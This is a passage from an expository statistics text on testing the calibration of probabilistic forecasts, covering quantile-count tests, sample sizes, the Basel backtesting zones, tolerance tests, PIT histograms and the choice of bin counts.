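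A true value counted as a surprise if it fell outside the two extremes. One group gave 1% and 99% quantiles, so 2% of the true values should have been surprises, but 46% were. Another group gave 0.1% and 99.9% quantiles, so 0.2% should have been surprises, but 40% were. A third group had to state the minimum and maximum possible values, and 47% of the true values fell outside them.

Alpert and Raiffa then asked three more groups ten questions, gave them a detailed report on their results, told them to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!" (a fractile is a quantile) and asked ten more. In two of the groups, surprises fell from 39% to 23%. In the third, which included students from other departments, they fell from 21% to 9%, still more than four times as many as there should have been.

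The middle halves of the distributions were also too narrow. The blog post *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025) notes that twice as many true values fell outside the range from the 25% to the 75% quantile as inside it, when the numbers should have been equal. The post calculates that, under a normal distribution, an interval containing a third of the outcomes must be about 1.56 times as wide to contain half. It therefore suggests writing down a range without worrying about its probability, then stretching it by a factor of 1.5 to get a 50% interval.

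The same calculation gives a much larger factor for the extremes. A supposed 98% interval that contains only 54% of the outcomes would have to be about three times as wide to contain 98% of them, so no single factor would have corrected both the middle and the tails of these students' distributions.

Other experiments found similar results, with exceptions. Hession and McCarthy (1974) gave 55 questions to 37 graduate students, and 47% of the true values were surprises, compared with an expected 2%. They had urged the students to check that the middle range held half of the probability, and most of those who changed their answers as a result narrowed the range. Weather forecasters did much better in a study by Murphy and Winkler. In 432 forecasts of the next day's high temperature, 54% of the outcomes fell in the middle half and 21% fell outside the 12.5% and 87.5% quantiles, compared with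 an expected 25%. Both counts are within two standard deviations of their expected values. Lichtenstein and colleagues couldn't tell whether the forecasters' success came from training, experience or the kind of quantity they were predicting. In another weather study, 28 participants were poorly calibrated.

*Measure-Observe-Remeasure* (2024) found overconfidence among people exploring data protected by a privacy method that adds random noise to the answers. The 14 participants gave 95% intervals, and nearly 70% of these contained the true answer. The rate varied widely between participants, and two gave intervals that always contained the answer.

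The wording of the question also affects the count, and therefore how overconfident people appear. An essay co-written by Matthew Mandelkern cites a study in which people's 80% intervals contained the true value 39% of the time when they gave a range, and 57% of the time when they answered a separate question for each endpoint.

### Scoring experts by their counts

Roger Cooke developed a method that uses such counts to decide how much weight to give each expert on a panel. The method, called the Classical Model, dates from the late 1980s. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) say its distinguishing feature is that it treats experts as statistical hypotheses. Besides the questions of interest, each expert answers calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn.

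Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, sets out the calculation. Suppose that an expert states the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for N quantities. These divide the possible values into four ranges with probabilities 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Let pᵢ be the stated probability of range i and sᵢ the share of true values that fell in it. The statistic is

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ),

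where the sum runs over the ranges and an empty range contributes zero. With only two ranges, below and above one quantile, this is Kupiec's statistic. With four ranges, it approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom if the expert is right and the answers are independent. The expert's score is the p-value.

An expert who answers ten questions and has 2, 3, 3 and 2 true values in the four ranges gets a statistic of 6.2 and a score of 0.10. A second expert, with 4, 1, 1 and 4, gets a statistic of 27.3 and a score of about 0.000005. Cooke weights each expert by the product of this score and a measure of how informative the expert's distributions are, rather than rejecting experts with low scores. Informativeness typically varies by less than a factor of 3 within a panel, while the scores vary by orders of magnitude, so an expert can't make up for poor calibration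 by being very precise.

Cooke acknowledges that ten questions allow only coarse distinctions. The expected number of true values in each outer range is 0.5, well below the common rule-of-thumb minimum of five, so the chi-square approximation is rough. Four of the first expert's ten 90% intervals missed the true value. For a calibrated expert, the exact binomial probability of four or more misses is only 0.013, yet this expert received a respectable score.

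### Many people, few questions

In Alpert and Raiffa's group with 46% surprises, 88 students answered the same ten questions, producing 880 distributions. If a true value is much higher than most people would guess, it surprises most of the students at once. Their errors on a question are related, so the 880 distributions are not independent trials.

The questions differed greatly. On the two of the ten that concerned the students' own group, only 17% of the true values were surprises. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn that an experimenter with only a few questions may happen to choose mostly deceptive ones, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia, and recommend using many questions to guard against this.

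We can calculate how much the shared questions matter. Suppose that m people answer every question, that different questions are independent, and that the entries of any two people on the same question have correlation ρ. The variance of the total count is then

np(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With m = 88, a correlation of just 0.1 makes the variance 9.7 times what the binomial formula gives, so the 880 answers carry about as much information as 91 independent ones. If everyone were always surprised together, the 880 answers would carry only as much information as 10 independent ones.

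The finding about surprises holds even under strong dependence. Correct forecasts produce 2% surprises on average whether or not the entries are independent, because averages add either way. A share that is never negative and averages 2% can reach 46% at most 2/46 = 4.3% of the time, since otherwise its average would exceed 2%. This limit covers the worst case, in which all ten questions could go wrong together. If the questions are even roughly unrelated, the probability is far smaller.

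The result for the middle halves is less secure. If the 880 answers were independent, two thirds falling outside the middle half would be ten standard deviations too many. But if the data are only as informative as ten independent answers, 7 or more would fall outside 17% of the time by chance. Hession and McCarthy's 55 questions provide better evidence. Only 25% of their true values fell in the middle half, which is 3.7 standard deviations too few even if we count each question as a single trial.

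Experts who share training and literature also make related errors. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) examined 40 panels with 698 experts and 10,189 forecasts. The average correlation between the PIT values of two experts answering the same questions was 0.39, while the correlation between questions was 0.06. A typical panel in Cooke's wider collection has 11 experts and 14 calibration questions, or 154 answers. If the ones and zeros were as strongly correlated as the PIT values, those answers would carry about as much information as 31 independent ones. Counting one expert's results over many questions is therefore safer than pooling a whole panel's results over a few. Cooke also found that the experts' hits and misses with their 90% intervals were much less related than the positions of their medians, so pooling does less harm to counts of misses than to counts of outcomes above or below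 the median.

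## Turning a count into a verdict

After getting a p-value, such as 0.041 for 17 outcomes below the 10% quantile instead of the expected 10, the checker still has to decide whether to accept the forecasts or send them back. Any rule for deciding can reject sound forecasts after an unlucky run (a type 1 error) or pass bad ones after a lucky run (a type 2 error). The significance level, α, is the highest probability of a type 1 error that the checker will accept. The probability of a type 2 error, β, depends on how bad the forecasts are, so we can only calculate it for a particular fault. The power of the rule, 1 − β, is the probability that it catches that fault.

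Suppose a forecaster claims 90% coverage, but the prediction intervals contain only 80% of outcomes, so 20% miss instead of 10%. To reject at most 5% of calibrated forecasters, a checker finds the smallest number of misses that a calibrated forecaster would reach or exceed at most 5% of the time, and rejects any forecaster with at least that many. If the outcomes are independent, the binomial distribution gives both this threshold and the chance that the overconfident forecaster reaches it.

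| Forecasts | Reject at | Sound forecasters rejected | Bad forecasters caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 or more misses | 4.3% | 37% |
| 50 | 10 or more misses | 2.5% | 56% |
| 100 | 16 or more misses | 4.0% | 87% |

With 20 forecasts, a forecaster who misses twice as often as claimed passes nearly two-thirds of the time. Rejecting at 4 misses instead of 5 would catch 59% of such forecasters but also reject 13% of well-calibrated ones. Reducing both errors at once requires more outcomes.

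### How many outcomes it takes

To find the number of outcomes needed, let p₀ be the claimed miss rate and p₁ the faulty rate we want to detect. If the forecasts are sound, the count has mean np₀ and standard deviation √(np₀(1 − p₀)). We put the cut-off z_α of these standard deviations above the mean, where z_α is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. If the forecasts are faulty, the count is centred on np₁, and the cut-off should lie z_β of its standard deviations below that, so that the count falls short of the cut-off only with probability β. Both descriptions refer to the same cut-off, so

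np₀ + z_α√(np₀(1 − p₀)) = np₁ − z_β√(np₁(1 − p₁)).

Solving for n gives

n = [ (z_α√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]².

This formula appears in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page of the US standards institute's statistics handbook. In its example, a factory manager wants to know whether the share of defective products has risen from 10% to 20%. Detecting 80% coverage where 90% is claimed is the same problem. With α = 5% and β = 10%, z_α is 1.645 and z_β is 1.282, so n is 102. The correction for using a continuous curve adds 1/(p₁ − p₀) = 10, which raises n to 112. A test that also rejects when there are too few misses uses α/2 in place of α, which raises the uncorrected figure to 122.

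The table applies the uncorrected formula to other rates, with α = 5%.

| Claimed rate | True rate | Outcomes for 80% power | Outcomes for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 69 | 102 |
| 10% | 15% | 253 | 362 |
| 10% | 11% | 5,728 | 8,001 |
| 5% | 10% | 150 | 221 |
| 1% | 2% | 793 | 1,178 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 8,027 | 11,935 |

The first three rows show that smaller faults take more outcomes to detect. The difference between the rates is squared in the denominator, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of outcomes needed.

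The last three rows show that checking further into the tail takes more outcomes. When p₀ is small, the formula gives about 12/p₀ outcomes to detect a doubled rate with 90% power, which is enough for a sound forecaster to produce about 12 exceedances. The check needs about 100 outcomes at the 10% quantile and about 12,000 at the 0.1% quantile. Almost none of those outcomes are exceedances, and each non-exceedance provides very little information about how often the rare event happens.

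The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for market risk*, part of the international standards for bank capital, provides an extreme case. It requires banks that model default losses to estimate the 99.9% quantile of those losses over a year. A bank gets one such outcome a year, so detecting a doubled exceedance rate with 90% power would take about 12,000 years. The document acknowledges that direct validation by standard methods will not be possible, and tells banks to rely more on indirect methods such as stress tests and scenario analyses.

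### The Basel rule for banks

Daily trading losses are easier to check because a bank collects about 250 outcomes a year. Each day the bank forecasts the 99% quantile of its loss, and a correct model should average 2.5 exceedances per 250 days. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, in the text current on 29 August 2026, sorts the count into three zones: green for 0 to 4 exceedances, amber for 5 to 9, and red for 10 or more.

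The zone affects how much capital the bank must hold. Part of the requirement is a multiplier times a 60-day average of the bank's modelled risk. The multiplier is 1.50 in the green zone. In the amber zone it rises with each exceedance, from 1.70 for five through 1.76, 1.83 and 1.88 to 1.92 for nine. In the red zone it is 2.00, a third more than in the green zone, and the supervisor may forbid the bank to use the model.

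The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the binomial probabilities on which these limits are based. We can use those probabilities to calculate how often models of different quality fall in each zone.

| True coverage | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (correct) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
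| 96% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A correct model leaves the green zone about 11% of the time, while a model with 98% coverage, which has twice as many exceedances as it should, stays in it about 44% of the time. No single cut-off would avoid both rejecting correct models and accepting inaccurate ones. Rejecting at one exceedance would reject 92% of correct models, while rejecting only at seven or more would accept 38% of models with 97% coverage. The Basel Committee gives this as its reason for having a middle zone, in which the supervisor, before taking action, should encourage the bank to present more information.

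The 11% is higher than the Committee's rule for setting the boundary might suggest. Amber begins at the first count for which a correct model has at least a 95% probability of producing that many exceedances *or fewer*. That count is five, where the probability is 95.88%. But this figure includes the probability of exactly five exceedances, which is already enough to put the bank in the amber zone. The probability of five or more is 10.8%. A conventional 5% test would reject the model only at six or more, which has a probability of 4.1%.

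These odds are for a single year. Over ten separate years, a correct model would leave the green zone at least once with probability 68%. The odds also assume that exceedances are independent, and the count doesn't show whether they were clustered.

In practice the supervisor uses the larger of two counts, one based on the bank's actual profits and losses and the other on hypothetical ones, calculated as if the bank had held the previous day's closing positions unchanged. The hypothetical count is used because trading during the day can produce losses that the forecast isn't meant to cover. Even if each count followed the binomial distribution exactly, the larger would reach five at least as often as either alone, so the true false alarm rate could be above 11%.

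The increases in the multiplier are meant to bring a faulty model back up to the 99% standard. Five exceedances in 250 days correspond to 98% coverage. For a normal distribution, the 99% quantile is 1.13 times as far from the centre as the 98% quantile, so the multiplier rises from 1.5 to 1.5 × 1.13 = 1.70. The same calculation for ten exceedances gives 1.99. If large losses are more common than a normal distribution implies, the increase may have to be larger. The calculation also treats the observed rate as the true rate, although the Clopper–Pearson interval for 5 exceedances in 250 days runs from 0.65% to 4.6%, which includes the correct rate of 1%.

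More data would make both errors less likely. If we apply the Committee's method to two years of outcomes, the amber zone begins at nine exceedances. A correct model then leaves the green zone 7% of the time, and a model with 98% coverage stays in it 33% of the time. Panopoulou, of Kent Business School, calls the regulatory one-year period "powerless" and finds that two years is a better compromise between having more data and keeping the data relevant to the bank's present model.

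Individual trading desks have separate limits. If a desk has more than 12 exceedances at the 99% level in 12 months, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level, the bank must calculate that desk's capital with the regulator's standard formula instead of its own model. These limits are very lenient. If a desk's 99% quantile actually has 95% coverage, the desk will have five times as many exceedances as it should on average, but it will exceed the limit of 12 only 48% of the time.

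### Rejecting only overconfidence

The Basel rule is a one-sided test, because it penalises a bank for too many exceedances but never for too few. The Canadian banks that greatly overstated their risk would have been green throughout. A supervisor may well accept that, since such banks hold more capital than they need. (With only 250 days, there would be little to gain from testing the other side anyway. A correct model has no exceedances in 8% of years, so at the 5% level even a perfect record isn't evidence of excessive caution.)

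Valentin recommends the same approach for prediction intervals in safety-critical systems. The checker rejects the forecasts only if too few outcomes fall inside the intervals. A robot near a cliff may drive over the edge if it overestimates how accurately it knows its position, whereas if its intervals are too wide, it only stays further away than necessary.

A one-sided test also has more power to detect miscalibration in the chosen direction, because all of α goes to that side. With 100 forecasts and 90% intervals, it rejects at 16 or more misses, while the two-sided test requires at least 17. If the true coverage is 80%, this raises the power from 81% to 87%. But the checker must choose the side before seeing the outcomes. Someone who first looks at whether the count is high or low, and then tests that side at 5%, will reject calibrated forecasts up to 10% of the time.

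The one-sided test is a poor choice when excess caution is expensive. A shop that orders enough stock to cover the 95% quantile of demand will waste food if that quantile is much too high, so it should test both sides. The one-sided test also needs a measure of sharpness alongside it, because anyone can pass by giving very wide intervals. Valentin's remedy for a forecaster who fails is to widen the distributions until the forecaster passes. This errs on the side of caution, but the widened forecasts need a test on new outcomes.

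### When there is too much data

So far the trouble has been too little data. With enough data, the opposite problem appears, and a test rejects almost every forecaster.

Suppose 10.5% of outcomes fall below a forecaster's 10% quantiles. Few users would care about the extra half a percentage point. After n forecasts, the count exceeds the value expected under the null hypothesis by 0.005n on average, and its standard deviation under that hypothesis is 0.3√n. The average z is the ratio of the two, √n/60, which is 0.17 for 100 forecasts, reaches the usual threshold of 1.96 at about 13,800, and is 16.7 for a million. The forecaster's error is the same throughout, but the excess grows in proportion to n and the noise only to √n, so with enough forecasts the test will detect any error, however small.

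Valentin gives a similar result for forecasts whose standard deviation is slightly too small. If the true standard deviation is larger by a fraction ε, a test based on the squared errors has an average z of about ε√(2n). This average reaches 1.96 at about 2,100 forecasts when ε is 3%, and at about 1.9 million when ε is 0.1%.

Real forecasts are never exactly right because they use convenient distributions, rounded numbers and parameters estimated from limited data. We therefore know, even before collecting outcomes, that the null hypothesis of perfect calibration is false, and in a large enough sample the p-value mostly reflects the sample size.

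### Testing with a tolerance

Valentin's solution, published in April 2026, is to decide in advance how much miscalibration is acceptable, and to reject only if the count would be surprising even for a forecaster at the edge of that tolerance. Let λ be the claimed coverage, ε the tolerance, and c the number of the n outcomes that fall inside their intervals. The rule is to reject if

c < the α/2 quantile of Binomial(n, λ − ε), or

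c > the 1 − α/2 quantile of Binomial(n, λ + ε).

If ε = 0, this is the ordinary two-sided test. Valentin suggests an ε between 0.01 and 0.05. A user who worries only about overconfidence can drop the second condition.

For example, we can test the 90% intervals from 10,000 forecasts with a tolerance of 2 percentage points and α = 5%. The lower distribution is Binomial(10,000, 0.88), which has a mean of 8,800 and a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.88 × 0.12) = 32.5. Its 2.5% quantile is about 8,800 − 1.96 × 32.5 = 8,736. The upper distribution is Binomial(10,000, 0.92), and its 97.5% quantile is about 9,253. If 8,900 outcomes fall inside their forecast intervals, the forecaster passes because 8,900 lies between these two quantiles. The ordinary test would reject, because 8,900 is 3.3 standard deviations below the expected 9,000.

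The following table shows which observed coverages pass each test, using the normal approximation.

| Forecasts | Ordinary test | With a 2-point tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 88.1% to 91.9% | 86.0% to 93.7% |
| 10,000 | 89.4% to 90.6% | 87.4% to 92.5% |
| 100,000 | 89.8% to 90.2% | 87.8% to 92.2% |

As n grows, the range for the ordinary test shrinks towards 90%. The other range shrinks towards 88% to 92%, so a forecaster whose true coverage is 89% remains acceptable however much data we collect.

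Valentin tried a tolerance, ε, on 365 daily forecasts of the maximum temperature at one weather station. The check tested coverage at 18 levels, using a stricter threshold for each to account for the number of tests. It rejected the forecasts when ε was 0 and passed them when ε was 0.02.

The tolerance makes small samples even less informative. With 100 forecasts and a 2-point tolerance, the rule rejects only at 20 misses or more. A forecaster whose true coverage is 80% then passes 46% of the time, compared with 19% under the ordinary two-sided test. A pass therefore doesn't show that the forecaster is within the tolerance.

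Valentin bases the rule on equivalence testing, a method from drug trials, but equivalence tests usually put the burden of proof on the other side. A new version of a drug counts as equivalent to the old one only if the data show that the difference is within the margin. The same standard for forecasts would require the whole confidence interval for the true coverage to lie between 88% and 92%. With the textbook 95% interval, this takes at least 865 outcomes, even when the observed coverage is exactly 90%. This stricter rule seems better when wrongly approving a forecaster could do serious harm and there are enough data.

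A tolerance in percentage points also works badly for extreme quantiles. For a bank's 99% quantile, a 2-point tolerance would accept 97% coverage, at which exceedances are three times as frequent as they should be, and its upper limit would be an impossible 101%. A tolerance set as a ratio makes more sense there, such as one and a half times the claimed exceedance rate.

### Reporting the size of the error

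Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022) advise against formally testing whether PIT values are uniform in most applied settings. Their paper, *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, describes a software package that several COVID-19 forecasting projects have used. They say such tests are "overly strict in practice", because they penalize even slight deviations so heavily that comparing models becomes very hard. They add that forecast errors are often correlated, for example among forecasts made on the same day, which violates the assumptions of the test.

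One alternative they offer is to report coverage. In their example data, a baseline model made 128 forecasts of COVID-19 cases and 128 of deaths in European countries. Its 90% intervals contained 73% of the outcomes for cases and 99% for deaths. Readers can see from these percentages that the case intervals were much too narrow and the death intervals too wide, which they could not see from a pair of tiny p-values.

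A coverage figure still needs a confidence interval. For cases, the Wilson interval runs from 64% to 80%. Like a test, it assumes independent outcomes, so it addresses the objection that tests are too strict but not the objection that outcomes are correlated. Because the forecasts covered a few countries over a few months, the real uncertainty is larger.

Confidence intervals show how large a calibration error might be, which is hard to tell from p-values alone. Suppose that one forecaster's 90% intervals contain 8,900 outcomes out of 10,000, and another's contain 85 out of 100. The ordinary test rejects the first forecaster, with a p-value of about 0.001, and passes the second, with a p-value of 0.15. But the confidence interval for the first forecaster's coverage is 88.4% to 89.6%, so the error is real but small. For the second it is 76.5% to 91.4%, so the forecaster could be either very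 well calibrated or seriously miscalibrated. A user who can tolerate a coverage error of 2 percentage points should accept the first forecaster and ask the second for more forecasts.

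## Counting in bins: the PIT histogram

A count at one quantile records only how many outcomes fell below it. If 17 of 100 outcomes fall below the 10% quantile, the p-value is the same whether the other 83 all lie just above it or are spread correctly over the rest of the distribution. A PIT histogram shows where all the outcomes fell.

A PIT histogram divides the interval from 0 to 1 into B bins of equal width and uses a bar to show how many of the n PIT values fall in each bin. If the forecasts are right and the PIT values are independent, each value lands in a given bin with probability 1/B, so each count is Binomial(n, 1/B), with mean n/B and variance n(1/B)(1 − 1/B). With 200 forecasts and 10 bins, the mean is 20, the variance is 18 and the standard deviation is about 4.2.

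The counts depend on one another because they add up to n. To find their covariance, give each PIT value an entry of 1 for the bin it lands in and 0 for every other bin. For any two bins, the product of the two entries is always 0, because a value can't be in both. The covariance of the two entries is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, or 0 − 1/B². Adding this up over n independent values gives −n/B², which is −2 in the example. Dividing by the variance of 18 gives a correlation of −1/9, so when one bar is tall, each of the others is slightly shorter on average. The counts follow the multinomial distribution, which extends the binomial to trials with more than two possible results.

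### Where the shapes come from

The expected share of PIT values in a bin is the true probability that the outcome falls between two neighbouring predicted quantiles. With ten bins, the forecaster gave each range a probability of 10%. A bar is therefore too tall where the forecast probability was too low, and too short where it was too high.

If a forecaster is overconfident, too many outcomes fall in the tails of the predictive distributions, and the histogram is U-shaped. If the distributions are too wide, too few outcomes fall in the tails, and the histogram has a hump in the middle. These two shapes are easy to confuse because narrow forecasts produce tall bars at the edges. If the forecasts are too high, outcomes land low in the predictive distributions and the bars slope down from left to right. If the forecasts are too low, the bars slope up.

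Suppose a forecaster's 95% intervals contain only 50% of outcomes, and both the forecasts and the outcomes are normally distributed around the same centre. The intervals extend 1.96 forecast standard deviations from the centre. Because they contain half of the outcomes, this distance equals 0.674 true standard deviations, so the forecast standard deviation is 0.674/1.96 = 0.344 of the true one. The predicted 10% quantile is then 1.28 × 0.344 = 0.44 true standard deviations below the centre, and 33% of outcomes fall below it. Another 33% fall above the 90% quantile, so the eight middle bars together contain the remaining 34%.

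Milder faults are harder to see. *The Probability Integral Transform (PIT)*, a tutorial for the Python package `scores`, simulates forecasters whose standard deviations are too small or too large by a factor of 1.3, or whose forecasts are too high by 0.3 standard deviations. The expected percentages of PIT values in each of ten bins are as follows.

| Forecasts | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
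|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | 16.2 | 9.7 | 8.5 | 7.9 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.9 | 8.5 | 9.7 | 16.2 |
| Too wide | 4.8 | 8.9 | 11.1 | 12.3 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 12.3 | 11.1 | 8.9 | 4.8 |
| Too high | 16.3 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 10.7 | 9.9 | 9.2 | 8.5 | 7.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 |

In the first row, almost all of the excess is in the two end bars.

A U doesn't prove that each distribution is too narrow. If half of the forecasts are one standard deviation too high and the other half one standard deviation too low, each end bar gets 20% of the PIT values even though every distribution has the right width. (Faults can also cancel out and leave the histogram flat.)

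### Pearson's chi-squared test

The usual test of the whole histogram is Pearson's chi-squared test, from 1900. It compares each observed count Oⱼ with the expected count E = n/B:

χ² = Σ (Oⱼ − E)² / E.

If the forecasts are right, (Oⱼ − E)² averages the variance, E(1 − 1/B), so each bin contributes 1 − 1/B on average and the total averages B − 1. For large n, the statistic approximately follows the chi-squared distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom. One degree is lost because the last count follows from the others. (With only two bins, one on each side of a quantile, χ² is the square of the z used for a single count.)

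Here are invented counts for 200 forecasts, with 20 expected in each bin.

| Bin | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 31 | 19 | 17 | 15 | 18 | 16 | 14 | 20 | 21 | 29 |
| (O − E)² | 121 | 1 | 9 | 25 | 4 | 16 | 36 | 0 | 1 | 81 |

The squares add up to 294, so χ² = 294/20 = 14.7. With nine degrees of freedom, the 5% threshold is 16.9 and the p-value is 0.10, so the test doesn't reject.

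χ² doesn't reflect the clear U in the counts because it ignores the order of the bars. It would be the same if the 31 and the 29 were anywhere else. Someone who had planned to check the 80% intervals would have counted 31 + 29 = 60 outcomes outside them, when 40 were expected. The exact two-sided p-value for that count is 0.001. With 200 outcomes, narrow forecasts like those in the first row of the earlier table would fail the ten-bin test about 91% of the time and the test of the 80% intervals about 98% of the time. The chi-squared test is for a checker who doesn't know what kind of fault to expect. It has some power against every kind of fault, but less against each one than a test designed for that fault. The checker must choose between these tests before seeing the outcomes, as with the side of a one-sided test.

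In the scores tutorial, the bars of the ideal forecaster's histogram differ only by chance. With 10,000 outcomes and 20 bins, each bar should hold about 5% of the values, and the actual bars ranged from 4.70% to 5.42%. These shares give a χ² of 19.6, close to the expected 19.

### Limits on each bar

Many PIT histograms have a band that shows how far each bar could plausibly vary by chance. *The long road to calibrated prediction uncertainty in computational chemistry* (2022) takes 95% limits from a Poisson distribution with mean n/B, which approximates the binomial when there are many bins. In our example, the Poisson and binomial limits are both 12 and 29, so the first bar, at 31, is above the band.

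That is weaker evidence than it looks, because the limits apply to one bar chosen in advance, and any of the histogram's ten bars could fall outside them. As Valentin points out, ten independent tests at the 5% level produce at least one false alarm with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Here the probability is 29%, because counts are whole numbers and a single bar falls outside 12 to 29 only 3.3% of the time. The slight negative correlation between the bars hardly changes this. With 20 bins at a full 5% each, the probability would be 64%.

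The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% equally among the bars. Each bar then gets 99.5% limits of 9 and 33, so the bar at 31 is inside them. The correction works no matter how the bars depend on one another, because the probability that at least one falls outside its limits can't exceed the sum of their separate probabilities.

### How many bins?

The result also depends on the number of bins. If we merge the ten invented counts in pairs, we get 50, 32, 34, 34 and 50, with a p-value of 0.078. If we merge them into two halves, we get 100 and 100, so the histogram is flat even though the forecasts look overconfident.

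A histogram with two bins can't show whether symmetrical distributions are too narrow or too wide, because half of the outcomes fall above a correct median whatever the width. With too many bins, each bin holds so few values that even a perfect forecaster's histogram looks uneven.

The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends varying the number of bins and choosing what "looks best". This is reasonable for describing data but risky for judging a forecaster, since a checker can usually find a number of bins that makes the forecasts look better or worse. Fixing the number before seeing the outcomes is safer.

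Heinrich (2020), in *On the number of bins in a rank histogram*, studied how people judge rank histograms by eye. A rank histogram is the counterpart of a PIT histogram for forecasts made of samples. More than 15 statisticians at the Norwegian Computing Center labelled 432 printed histograms according to whether they thought the underlying data were uniform. Heinrich then looked for a simple rule to reproduce their decisions. The best rule was to divide each bar's height by its height in a flat histogram, average the squared deviations of these ratios from 1, and reject uniformity if the average was above 0.1. It matched the statisticians' decisions four times out of five.

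That average is χ²/n, so the rule rejects when χ² exceeds n/10. With 100 forecasts and 10 bins, the threshold is 10, and the rule rejects a perfect forecaster about 35% of the time. With thousands of forecasts, it almost never rejects a perfect forecaster, but forecasts with real faults can also pass. The narrow forecasts in the earlier table have a long-run average of 0.10, so they would remain borderline under this rule however many outcomes the checker collected.

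Heinrich calculated how many bins would keep such false alarms at a chosen rate.

| Forecasts | 5% false alarms | 10% | 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 bins | 3 bins | 5 bins |
| 100 | 5 bins | 6 bins | 9 bins |

Heinrich advises against ever using two bins. Three are enough to show a slope, a U or a hump, and six or eight generally show more complicated shapes, such as the S that can result from forecasts with the wrong skew. The paper recommends at most about 10 bins in general, and at most five when there are fewer than 100 forecasts. These numbers are for judging histograms by eye, and Heinrich prefers a formal test, particularly in small samples.

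### The best number for a test

In *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, Alon Kipnis (2026) works out how many bins a formal test can use. Kipnis measures miscalibration by ε, the total area between the density of the PIT values and the flat density of a calibrated forecaster. Binning can only reduce ε, because an excess in one part of a bin can cancel a shortfall in another.

Using more bins reduces the cancellation but adds noise. If the binned discrepancy is still ε, the fault raises the average χ² by roughly nε² or more, however many bins there are. The standard deviation of χ² for a calibrated forecaster is about √(2B), so the ratio of signal to noise is at least about

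u = nε² / √(2B).

If we put the cut-off halfway between the two averages, a false alarm and a missed fault each require a deviation of u/2 standard deviations. Let R be the highest acceptable sum of the two error probabilities, and let z be the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability R/2. Then u must be at least 2z, which gives a maximum number of bins:

B = n²ε⁴ / (8z²), rounded down.

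In Kipnis's example, the density of the PIT values rises and falls 50 times between 0 and 1, by up to 20% either way. With 10 bins, each bar covers exactly five waves, so the expected histogram is flat. The total area ε is 0.127. With 5,000 forecasts and R = 0.1, the formula allows 303 bins, which are narrow enough to show nearly all of the discrepancy.

Kipnis (2026), in *Sharp Lower Bound on the Minimax Risk for Multinomial Uniformity Testing*, proves that among all tests of the counts, one based on the sum of (Oⱼ − E)² − Oⱼ over the bins has the lowest total error against the worst fault of a given size. The proof applies in the limit where the number of forecasts, n, and the number of bins both become large, with the number of bins growing at least in proportion to n. When n is fixed, this statistic ranks histograms exactly as Pearson's χ² does, because the counts add up to n.

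For smaller samples, the formula is only a rough guide. The narrow forecasts in the earlier table have an ε of about 0.25, so with 200 outcomes and R = 0.1 the formula allows seven bins. For a fault half as large, it gives less than one bin, so 200 outcomes are too few for such low error rates.

Kipnis's 303 bins are meant to protect against every pattern of a given size, including rapid waves, whereas Heinrich sets a limit of about 10, finding it hard to imagine an informative shape that would need more. Most plausible faults in forecasts, such as wrong centres, widths or tails, affect broad stretches of the PIT scale, so about 10 bins seem a sensible default even for a formal test.

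Using far more bins than necessary can considerably weaken a test. Flanagan, Kasha and colleagues (2026), in *Two-stage residual learning for calibrated uncertainty in solar irradiance forecasts*, sorted about 16,000 outcomes into 1,000 bins, or 16 per bin. Their two-stage method trains a second neural network to predict the distribution of the first one's errors. Its one-hour-ahead forecasts for Austin passed the chi-squared test with a p-value of 0.47.

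But the same forecasts' 95% intervals contained only 92.5% of the outcomes, leaving about 1,200 outside when 800 were expected. In a direct binomial count, that excess is 14.5 standard deviations. In the 1,000-bin test, it adds about 210 to a statistic with mean 999 and standard deviation 45, which is less than five standard deviations. Even that should normally have been enough for rejection, so the p-value and the coverage are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different sets of outcomes.

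### Unequal bins for large losses

Bins don't need equal widths. A bank regulator cares mostly about large losses, so it makes sense to use one wide bin for ordinary days and several narrow bins in the tail. Kratz, Lok and McNeil (2018) tested this idea in *Multinomial VaR Backtests*. They were interested in expected shortfall, which is the average loss on days when the loss exceeds a given quantile and so depends on the shape of the whole tail.

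Kratz and colleagues' test with four levels uses the 97.5%, 98.125%, 98.75% and 99.375% quantiles of the predicted loss. These divide the PIT scale into one bin with probability 97.5% and four with probability 0.625% each. In the simulations, the forecaster always used a normal distribution with the right mean and standard deviation, but the actual losses came from t distributions, which have heavier tails, especially when the degrees of freedom are few. They simulated 10,000 records for each case and measured how often each test rejected the forecasts at the 5% level.

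| Days | Actual losses | One count at 97.5% | One count at 99% | Four levels | Eight levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | t, 5 degrees | 4% | 18% | 13% | 14% |
| 250 | t, 3 degrees | 4% | 14% | 12% | 15% |
| 250 | Skewed t, 3 degrees | 5% | 31% | 26% | 31% |
| 1,000 | t, 5 degrees | 7% | 33% | 40% | 46% |
| 1,000 | t, 3 degrees | 10% | 22% | 54% | 60% |
| 1,000 | Skewed t, 3 degrees | 10% | 66% | 82% | 88% |

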